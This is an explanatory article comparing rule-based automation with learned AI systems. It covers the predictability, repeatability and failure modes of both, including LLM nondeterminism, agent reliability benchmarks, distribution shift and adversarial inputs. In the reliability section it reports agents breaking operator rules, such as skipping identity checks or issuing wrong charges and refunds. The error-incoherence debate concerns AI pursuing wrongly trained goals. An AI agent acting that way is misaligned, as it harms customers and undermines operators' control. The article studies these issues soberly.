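# How AI decision-making differs from rule-based automation: predictability, explainability and failure modes

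## Written rules and learned decision functions

Automatic decision-making lets a machine choose actions without a person making each choice. For most of its history, engineers built it by writing instructions. A thermostat switches a heater at set temperatures, an autopilot steers by a formula, and a factory robot repeats a stored path. These are all rule-based automation, in which decisions follow thresholds, formulas, state machines (lists of modes, with conditions for moving between them) or if-then rules that people wrote. In a learned system, decisions come from numbers, called parameters, that an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit data or earn a reward. Image classifiers and large language models are learned systems, and so is much of the software in self-driving cars.

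Engineers and regulators usually compare rule-based and learned systems on predictability, explainability and failure modes. Predictability is how well someone who knows the system can tell in advance what it will do with a given input. Explainability is how well a person can find out why the system made a particular decision. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, with its own cause and signs.

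One description fits both kinds of machine. At any moment there is an input x (sensor readings, a form, a message) and an internal state s (whatever the machine has stored from earlier). From these it computes an action a and a new state s′:

(a, s′) = f(x, s)

The whole comparison is about where the function f comes from.

### Rules that people write

A thermostat meant to keep a room near 20 °C turns the heating on below 19.5 °C, turns it off above 20.5 °C, and otherwise changes nothing. Its input is the temperature, and its state is whether the heating is already on, so at 20 °C the heating stays on in a room that is warming up and stays off in one that is cooling down. The thermostat has two thresholds because, with only one, tiny fluctuations in the reading would switch the boiler on and off every few seconds. The temperature therefore cycles around 20 °C, as in the household example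 in Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, where a well-insulated house cools more slowly than its furnace warms it.

This is feedback control. The controller measures a quantity, acts on the difference between the measured and the wanted value, and measures again. A thermostat's action is all or nothing, which would make for an unpleasant flight, so autopilots use graded corrections. The usual formula is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) law:

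u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ + Kd · de(t)/dt

Here e(t) is the error, such as the selected altitude minus the actual one, and u(t) is the command, such as how far to raise the nose. The proportional term grows with the present error. On its own, it can leave the aircraft permanently slightly low if holding altitude takes a steady nose-up command, because the term is zero whenever the error is zero. The integral term adds up past errors, so the command keeps changing until the remaining error is gone. The derivative term extrapolates the error a short way ahead and reduces the command as the aircraft approaches the selected altitude. Åström and Hägglund (2019) guess that engineers install billions of such control loops every year. People often tune the three gains Kp, Ki and Kd by trial and error, so data play some part even here, but each gain has a stated function.

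An autopilot also has modes, and written conditions govern the changes between them. In the aircraft manual *TM 1-1510-225-10*, the flight director (the unit that computes steering commands) has a mode for capturing a selected altitude. When the aircraft reaches that altitude, the flight director cancels the capture mode and switches to altitude hold. On the equipment in Garmin's *Flight Director Modes*, the pilot normally selects pitch and roll modes separately, and a default applies if the pilot selects none. The display shows armed modes in white and active ones in green. Pilots can understand these rules, but only if they have read them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells pilots that they must know what each mode in their particular system is programmed to do and what cancels it, because two otherwise identical aircraft can have very different autopilots.

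Operators give factory robots their rules by demonstration. OSHA (1987), the US workplace-safety agency, described the "teach-and-repeat" technique, in which an operator uses a hand-held control to steer the arm slowly through the job, in steps such as up-down and left-right, and the robot then repeats them. A person therefore chooses every point on the path, even though nobody types it out. Separate safety rules stop the arm if, for instance, a gate in the fence is open or a person is in front of a presence sensor. In its later technical manual, OSHA calls the motion predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, but adds that application programs are typically complex and that a rare movement may surprise a worker standing next to the robot.

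Expert systems apply written rules to matters of judgement. Specialists state what they know as if-then rules, and a general program called the inference engine applies them. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, is the classic example. An expert system for boiler faults might contain the rule "if the burner is lit and the radiators stay cold, suspect the pump" and another that begins "if the pump is suspect and has power". The engine finds all rules whose conditions hold, picks one by a fixed procedure, adds its conclusion to the stored facts and starts again. Each rule is readable on its own, but the combined effect of several hundred is harder to see because it depends on the order in which the engine applies them.

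### The same thermostat, fitted to data

Suppose a manufacturer has a year of minute-by-minute logs from a house with the two-threshold thermostat and wants a small neural network to do the same job. The network has five inputs: the room temperature, the room temperature ten minutes earlier, the outdoor temperature, the hour of the day, and whether the heating is on. Each of its 16 hidden units multiplies the five inputs by its own five weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A single output unit multiplies those 16 results by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a number p between 0 and 1. The heating runs when p is above 0.5.

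The weights and constants are the parameters. The hidden units have 16 × 5 weights and 16 constants, which makes 96, and the output unit has 16 weights and one constant, so the network has 113 parameters. An engineer chose the inputs, the number of units and the 0.5, but nobody chooses the values of the 113 parameters.

They start out random, and the first decisions are nonsense. To improve them the engineer defines a loss, one number that measures how badly the outputs match the logs. A common choice takes, for every logged minute, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what really happened, and averages these. If the heating was on and p was 0.9, that minute adds 0.11 to the sum; if p was 0.1, it adds 2.30. The training procedure then works out for each parameter θ whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss L, and moves it a small step η the other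 way:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

After many thousands of such steps, the network's outputs match the logs in almost every case. The logs are its training data, which *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines as data used to train an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters". The manufacturer usually then freezes the parameters and ships the product, so the system stops learning and f is as fixed as any written rule.

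Fitting parameters to recorded answers is called supervised learning. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate it with a spam filter trained on e-mails that people have labelled as spam or not. Where no one has a list of right answers, engineers can instead supply a reward, an approach called reinforcement learning. The thermostat might lose points for every minute outside a comfortable range and for every unit of gas burned. The training procedure tries out actions and adjusts the parameters to favour those that earned more points. Reinforcement learning can find solutions that its designers did not have. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that a drone trained in this way beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, although human champions easily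 outflew such drones after a small change to the track.

The fitted thermostat switches at the input combinations where p crosses 0.5. All 113 of its parameters can affect where that happens, and 19.5 °C is not stored as one of them. An engineer can find the switching temperature by experiment, holding the other four inputs fixed and sweeping the room temperature. The result may be 19.4 °C on a January night and 19.8 °C on a May afternoon, because season and hour were correlated with heating in the logs and the fit made some use of them. A single weight also has no meaning by itself. Doubling all the numbers going into one hidden unit and halving the weight coming out of it changes six or seven parameters but leaves every decision the same.

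The written rule is also a weighted sum, so the arithmetic doesn't cause this. Let T be the room temperature in °C, and let s be 1 if the heating is on and 0 if it is off. The heating should run whenever 19.5 + s − T is above zero (ignoring a reading of exactly 20.5 °C). Every number here has a meaning because a person chose it to represent something. Training rewards agreement with the logs and gives no extra reward for a tidy form like this.

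### Why anyone accepts a learned function

The network is a poor choice for heating a room. Trained on the logs, it can at best copy a rule short enough to fit on a label. It might improve on that rule only if it were trained with a reward instead, perhaps by starting the heating early on cold mornings.

For some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera picture, nobody can write an adequate rule. One colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about six million numbers, and no threshold on any of them separates a person from a lamp post. A rule such as "upright, two legs, walking pace" would miss a wheelchair user or a child half hidden by a van. Before deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), engineers designed by hand the visual features that a classifier should use. According to the National Academies, the move to learned features cut the error rate on ImageNet,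 a standard image-recognition test, from 26 percent to under 3 percent. That result is consistent with the European Commission's judgement that systems built on predefined rules cannot cope with traffic, where the number of possible situations is practically infinite.

A driving network has the same kinds of parts as the small thermostat, but far more of them. It takes in images and other sensor data and uses millions of parameters or more to estimate the positions and likely paths of other road users or, in some designs, to control the steering and braking directly.

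Written rules similarly fail on free text, because no one can list every way a customer might ask for a refund. A language model has billions of parameters. It takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training first raises the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Later rounds commonly reward the model for answers that people preferred or for success on tasks with a checkable result. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a code runner. An ordinary program passes the model's text to the tool, appends the result to the transcript and runs the model again. In the terms used above, x is the latest result, s is the transcript so far, and a is the next tool call.

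### Mixed systems, and the line in EU law

Not all AI is learned from data. Expert systems, for example, count as AI but contain nothing learned. Some learned systems are also easy to read. A small decision tree sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, which anyone can follow even when an algorithm has chosen them from data. Most products on sale combine written rules with learned parts.

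| System | What people wrote | What a procedure fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Two-threshold thermostat | Both thresholds | Nothing |
| Expert system | The rules and the inference engine | Nothing |
| Adaptive controller | The control law and the method of adjusting it | The gains, during operation |
| Small decision tree | The list of inputs, the permitted size | The questions and their cut-off values |
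| Driving software | Often speed limits, emergency stops, parts of route planning | Recognition of objects, prediction of their paths |
| Language-model agent | Instructions, list of tools, permissions | The model's parameters |

Factory robots have been shifting toward the lower rows of this table. OSHA notes that advances in AI let robot systems adjust their own programming when sensor readings change, and that this can create new hazards. Some of the written parts in the lower rows are safeguards around the learned parts.

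Lawmakers have had to draw a line somewhere in this range. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Under Recital 12 in the Act's preamble, the term should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The same recital counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques. An expert system fits both descriptions, since people wrote all its rules and a program draws inferences from them.

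The European Commission published draft guidelines on 6 February 2025. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm commentary, found no obvious logic in the draft's examples and argued that they magnified the contradiction in the recital. The text the Commission adopted on 29 July 2025 is not binding and does not remove the difficulty. It names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but some pages later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It lists search methods among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-made formula. It also excludes some learned components, such as a model that speeds up the calculations for clouds in a weather simulation.

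The two-threshold thermostat is plainly outside the definition because it follows fixed rules programmed by humans. The fitted thermostat is harder to classify. As a neural network trained on data, it would normally fall within the definition, but the Commission also excludes systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" can match. Its example is predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A network that only reproduces two thresholds may well fall under this exclusion.

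## Repeatability: whether the same input gives the same decision

A trained network, like rule-based automation, is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, although people often say that AI is not. The network's parameters are fixed once training stops, so the fitted thermostat makes the same decision every time it is given the same five readings. When a learned system does vary, the cause is usually in the software and hardware that run the network. People notice this variation most with language models.

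### Randomness added on purpose

A separate piece of software has to turn a language model's next-token probabilities into a single token. Usually it draws one at random, as in a weighted lottery. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. If the model computes a score zᵢ for token i, the probability of drawing that token is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

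If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, their probabilities at 0.5 are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1. Developers keep some randomness because many users want varied output, for example when they ask for ten slogans.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. A developer can fix the seed, or set the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token. Either setting should make the answers identical, but commercial services still return different answers to the same question at temperature zero.

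### How other people's requests change an answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to the way computers add. They store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 is rounded to 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. In the article's test, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

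Speed differences between the cores of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models are commonly blamed for changes in the order from one request to the next, but they generally aren't the cause. A GPU's cores work in parallel, and if each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core is fastest. Some GPU programs work this way, but the ones that compute a language model's output generally don't. When He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

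The order changes because of other customers. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and runs them through the network together, as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can work out whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would stand idle, so the program splits each long sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. Mathematically the sum is the same, but the additions happen in a different order and the last digits can differ. No information passes from one customer's request to another's. In the notation used earlier, the function has acquired a hidden input, the batch size b:

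(a, s′) = f(x, s, b)

The server as a whole is deterministic, since exactly the same set of requests would produce the same answers. But a single user cannot see or control the other requests in that set, so the same input from that user gets varying answers.

A difference in the last digit rarely changes a decision, but it can when two tokens are almost tied for first place. Once the software picks a different token, each later token is based on a different text, and the two answers become increasingly different.

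Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

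The solution is to add the numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. This is hardest in attention, where the model combines information from earlier tokens. Standard software splits a long sum into a number of pieces that depends on the current load. The new version fixes the size of the pieces, so a sum of 1,000 terms always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this and similar changes to two other operations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

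Repeatable answers took longer to generate. In a speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improvements to the attention step. Thinking Machines had put little work into optimisation, so a finished product would probably have a smaller slowdown than this one of about 60 percent. The guarantee of repeatability also covers only one combination of hardware and software, so a different GPU or library version may give a different answer.

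The experiment used a single prompt, and both birthplaces are correct, so it is weak evidence of how often a decision changes. A changed token would hardly matter to a customer asking for a biography, but it matters more when the token is "approve" or "refuse", or the name of the tool that an AI agent calls next.

### The same task, five times

Small differences can grow more in agents, because each action affects what the model reads next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the result for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the second, τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service, talking to a simulated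 customer and changing bookings in a database. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each model attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) don't offer that setting. The team then scored four properties, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering.

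| Property | What the team measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same across runs | Low for outcomes in all models |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | High, except for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better calibration, mixed success at spotting failures |
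| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models |

"Predictability" is narrower here than elsewhere in this comparison. It concerns only what an agent's own confidence reveals about its chance of success.

For consistency of outcomes, let p be the share of runs in which the agent solves a particular task. The task's score is

C = (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that solves a task in 4 of 5 runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36. With 3 of 5 it scores 0.04, and with 5 of 5 it scores 1. An agent that fails all 5 runs also scores 1, because its results are perfectly consistent.

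Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and even the latest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. An agent tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. The tokens and computing time it used also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. GAIA agents use the live web, so some of the inconsistency measured there may come from pages changing between runs.

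To test rewording, the team had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users, and compared agents' accuracy on these with their accuracy on the originals. It also made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 percent, renamed data fields and changed date formats. Most agents handled the failed calls and new formats well. Rewording caused more problems, even though the meaning had not changed. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped markedly on GAIA. The team suggests that an airline's database permits only a few sensible actions, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a completely different search.

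After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if its ratings match how often it is right, so that tasks rated at 80 succeed about 80 percent of the time. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, Claude models in particular. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination has generally risen on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated or got worse. Anyone who wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs good discrimination as well as calibration, because an agent that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings don't help to find the tasks it got wrong.

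The team used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. The team left safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. That score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

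The team's public dashboard gives an example of this for successive versions of a model. Between Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, accuracy rises from 60.3 to 79.5 percent and discrimination from 0.567 to 0.720, but outcome consistency rises only from 0.795 to 0.829. With five runs per task, these consistency scores correspond to about six to eight of the 26 tasks succeeding on some runs and failing on others for GPT-5.2, and roughly five to seven for GPT-5.5.

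Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each. Their choice of measures was partly subjective, and the model that judged safety has reliability problems itself. Testing at temperature zero may also make agents look steadier than they are in products that use a higher temperature to gain accuracy.

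They also answer two objections. One is that reliability needs no separate measurement, since a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy is trivially consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, and imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. For example, two agents might each succeed in 80 percent of runs on ten tasks. If one always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, its consistency is 1. If the other solves each task in four of five runs, its consistency is 0.36. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it fails, but can't do the same with the second because it might fail on any task.

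The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool. The paper acknowledges this and says users should weight or drop measures to suit the application. This seems right, and it means the single overall score is less informative than the individual measures.

### Success every time

For unattended work, an agent's chance of succeeding several times in a row is often more relevant than its average success rate. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Researchers call the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k. The two can differ widely, and some published results give only pass@k, the higher figure.

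The independence assumption matters because the 90 percent could also come from an agent that always solves the same nine tasks out of ten. In that case, all eight attempts at a randomly chosen task would succeed 90 percent of the time. Only repeated runs can show which kind of agent it is, and five may be too few. An agent with a 90 percent chance of solving a task on each run will solve it in all five runs 59 percent of the time. No such test comes close to verifying the rate aviation aims for, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

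*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times and included newer models. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89 percent of the tasks at least once, but its estimated pass^20, the chance of solving a task 20 times in a row, was only 17.60 percent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53 percent, followed closely by GPT-6 Astra at 46.89 percent. Astra ranked only fifth on average success, at 58.31 percent. If each of its attempts had an independent 58 percent chance of success, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about twice in 100,000 tries. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks that it solves nearly every time. The older GPT-5.2 was much less consistent. It solved 44 tasks on all 20 runs, 77 on none, and the other 386 on some runs but not others.

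Astra shows the same consistency in programming. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on unfamiliar software, it earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on more tasks, 47 compared with 36. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would therefore prefer Opus, while someone who gets only one attempt might prefer Astra. Astra's failures can also be consistent. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, its success rate was the same whether passing a task required at least one success in three attempts or three, which means it failed all three attempts at any task it failed once.

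Averages hide much of this variation. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks that involve operating a computer from screen images. It passed 52.5 percent both times, but 17.3 percent of the tasks changed outcome, with as many new failures as new successes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in repeated runs, but only half of them passed every time. The amount of variation also differed between series of runs. A Claude Sonnet model gave varying results on 25.3 percent of tasks in one series and on 46.0 percent in another, which used the same configuration on a subset of the same tasks.

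These results suggest that some recent models give much more consistent decisions than earlier ones on particular kinds of work, but they don't show that newer models are consistent in general. The benchmarks also differ too much to compare their percentages directly.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Repeated runs can also show what kind of mistakes a system makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the error into two parts:

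Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. The authors call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = Variance / Error

When the agent's code passes a single automatic check in a share p of runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p. This is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). With 4 passes in 5 runs, the error is 0.2, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance. The error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, is therefore 80 percent. If the code never passes, all of the error comes from bias.

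Researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all available by mid-2025. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. For the knowledge tests, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so some of that variance came from different inputs. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the errors in the longer attempts were considerably more scattered.

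Model size had no such uniform effect. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, while on the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Averaging the answers from several attempts made the variance fall in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for a quiz question, but it can't correct a payment that the agent has already sent.

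The authors inferred from this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

One critic objected that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong, and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. The critic added that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and saw no basis for conclusions about far more capable systems. The arithmetic above supports the complaint about the ratio. If an agent improves from passing a check in 1 run out of 5 to passing it in 4, its error falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but its error-incoherence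 rises from 20 to 80 percent.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that the ratio was meant to describe what the errors look like, not how many there are. He would also prefer the critic's nearly unbiased model because, if it did pursue a wrong goal, that goal would vary from run to run. He conceded that the relation with size is complex and that the blog post was hasty, but he stood by the finding on length. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and warn that AI may still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that people trained into it.

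A different critic questioned the finding on length, suggesting that some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and three that a long argument can. Longer attempts at the same question would then vary more, whichever model was answering. If so, the correlation would still hold, but it would not be evidence that longer reasoning itself makes a model less consistent. The paper did not test any mechanism, so this remains unresolved. The correlation is still useful in practice because it suggests that, on long tasks, a second attempt is likely to fail differently from the first, if it fails at all.

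### When written automation varies

Programs written by people can also vary from run to run. In the shared total described above, an example from Thinking Machines, a person wrote every instruction, yet the rounding can differ each time. Such a program is less repeatable than a neural network that adds in a fixed order.

Timing causes similar problems on a larger scale. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a minute may catch a brief dip below 19.5 °C one evening and miss an identical dip the next. Two programs that update the same record can leave different results depending on which writes last, as in the race condition behind the AWS cloud outage of October 2025. Hardware can also alter a stored number while a program is running, and such corruption led to urgent repairs on Airbus A320s the same year. Engineers of safety-critical software work hard to exclude this variation. As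 Rabanser and colleagues note, aviation standards require deterministic behaviour. That requirement would be unnecessary if written code were automatically deterministic.

Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong. An engineer who can reproduce a failure exactly can change one thing and see whether the failure disappears. Repeatability is much less help in predicting what a system will do. With the modified software, the Qwen model gave the same answer about Feynman 1,000 times, but nobody could have predicted that answer by inspecting the model's 235 billion parameters. If the model had named the wrong city, it would have repeated that error every time.

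The fitted thermostat might likewise switch the heating on in a room already at 26 °C, because some combination of hour and outdoor temperature never occurred in its logs, and it would do so whenever that combination came up. An owner can rule this out for the two-threshold thermostat by reading its label, but has to test the fitted one, and each test covers only one set of readings.

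## Behaviour on inputs that nobody tested

Suppose the temperature sensor in a warm room fails and reports −40 °C. The two-threshold thermostat turns the heating on, because −40 is below 19.5, and keeps it on while the fault lasts. That is the wrong decision, but anyone who had read the rule could have predicted it before the thermostat left the factory, and could have added a rule to ignore readings below, say, −10 °C.

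If the room temperature reads −40 °C now and read 20 °C ten minutes earlier, the fitted thermostat might heat or might not, and an engineer has to compute its output to find out. Its logs contain no reading of −40 °C. Each of the 16 hidden units outputs either zero or a straight-line function of the readings, so if the room temperature falls while the other four inputs stay fixed, the total that the output unit converts into p follows a line with at most 16 bends. After the last bend, p eventually approaches 1 and the heating runs if the line rises as the temperature falls, or p approaches 0 and the heating stays off if the line drops. Training had no readings that cold with which to correct the slope, so good agreement with the logs between 15 and 25 °C doesn't determine which will happen.

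### One test for a whole region

A written rule divides its possible inputs into regions and handles all inputs within a region the same way. The two-threshold thermostat has three regions: below 19.5 °C, above 20.5 °C and in between. A tester can pick one reading from each region, test the middle one with the heating both on and off, and add readings exactly at the thresholds, where programmers tend to confuse "below" with "at or below". If the thermostat works at 12 °C, it also works at 11 °C, because the same line of code handles both.

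A program with twenty independent yes-or-no conditions has more than a million possible combinations, and nobody tests them all. Rule-based programs therefore also receive untested inputs, but an engineer can still check which conditions an input satisfies and follow the rules to find the output.

Each of the fitted network's 16 hidden units is either active or at zero, which divides the space of five inputs into at most 6,885 regions, with a single weighted sum applying in each. None of these regions corresponds to a condition that a person had in mind, such as "too cold". The boundary where p crosses 0.5 can run through any of them, so one successful test doesn't show that the network will decide correctly in the rest of that region. In a vision network with millions of units, nobody could list the regions.

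The National Academies point out that in a learned system the data act as the specification (the statement of what the system must do), and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every camera image combined with every laser scan. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should get a response between the responses to those examples. For example, a network that heats at 18 °C and at 19 °C should also heat at 18.5 °C.

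Written rules aren't smooth everywhere either. The thermostat's action changes abruptly between 19.49 and 19.51 °C, but a person chose that threshold, whereas a learned function can have jumps that nobody knows about. The smoothness assumption also covers only inputs that lie between examples, and −40 °C is outside their range.

### Shifts, shortcuts and small changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use. The National Academies give three causes, including training data that don't cover the whole operating domain, the set of conditions for which a system is designed and approved. A network trained on clear pictures of stop signs has trouble with the same signs in harsh conditions, and a grasping robot's success rate falls drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. Another cause is simulation,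 which developers often need for situations that are rare and dangerous on real roads, but which never matches reality completely.

The remaining cause is a change in how often familiar kinds of input occur. Training usually minimises the average error, so it tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain some on common ones, and the error rate rises if the rare cases become common. Suppose a medical classifier is wrong on 2 percent of common cases and 30 percent of rare ones. At a university hospital where 1 percent of patients are rare cases, it is wrong 2.3 percent of the time. At a veterans' hospital where they make up 20 percent, the same classifier is wrong 7.6 percent of the time.

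Smoothness also does not help when a network has learned the wrong feature. A system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background to identify bears. A feature like this, which accompanies the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it, is called a shortcut. Snow was good evidence in those pictures, so the loss did not favour muzzles and ears over it. Test pictures from the same collection would contain the same coincidence, so a high score on them would not expose the shortcut. The fitted thermostat's use of the hour is also a mild shortcut, and it would stop working if the owner started working night shifts.

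An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers, and in digital images the alteration can be too small to see. Simple arithmetic explains how this is possible. If a score is a weighted sum of many inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the attacker can raise the score by

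ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the weight of input i. With five inputs this is usually small. A colour frame has about six million, so a change far below what the eye can notice may add up to a large one in the score. Deep networks are not single weighted sums, but over short distances they often behave much like one.

Defences have improved but have not solved the problem. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best networks on RobustBench, a standard test of image classifiers under attack, still classified not much more than 70 percent of images correctly. These attacks deliberately search for the worst possible change to an image. Random camera noise of the same size is much less likely to produce a harmful change, so the figure matters most where somebody has a motive to attack.

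### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A system that could recognise unfamiliar inputs might stop or call a person. A simple range check can detect the thermostat's −40 °C reading, but not five individually ordinary readings that have never occurred together.

The difficulty is greater for a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can show which road the car is on, but detecting fog requires a camera. The National Academies note that if a learned component interprets the image, the check on whether the car is inside its operating domain has errors of its own.

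Novelty detection compares a network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of known ones. But a classifier's training produces only the features needed to tell its classes apart, so a new object that differs from the known ones in some other way can have a familiar representation. The bear classifier, for example, might place a sheep on a snowy hillside among the ordinary bears. Developers try to prevent this with more varied training data, but no dataset is guaranteed to vary in every way that will matter. New kinds of vehicle also keep appearing on roads that a car is approved for, so developers have to keep collecting data and retraining.

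Caution can make up for some of this. If a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and approach until it can. This works only when the system detects that its identification is uncertain, which it fails to do when a new object looks like a familiar one.

### Robots after the camera moves

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The best of these models succeed in more than 95 percent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. To measure the effect of unfamiliar conditions, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the scenes in seven ways, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the position of the objects. They tested ten models and then published the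 10,030 variations as a benchmark. *RoboSeed* and *ΔWAM* (both October 2026) report results for newer models on this benchmark.

| Model (success in percent) | Unchanged scene | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, in Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, in Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 |
| ABot-M0, in *RoboSeed* | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 |
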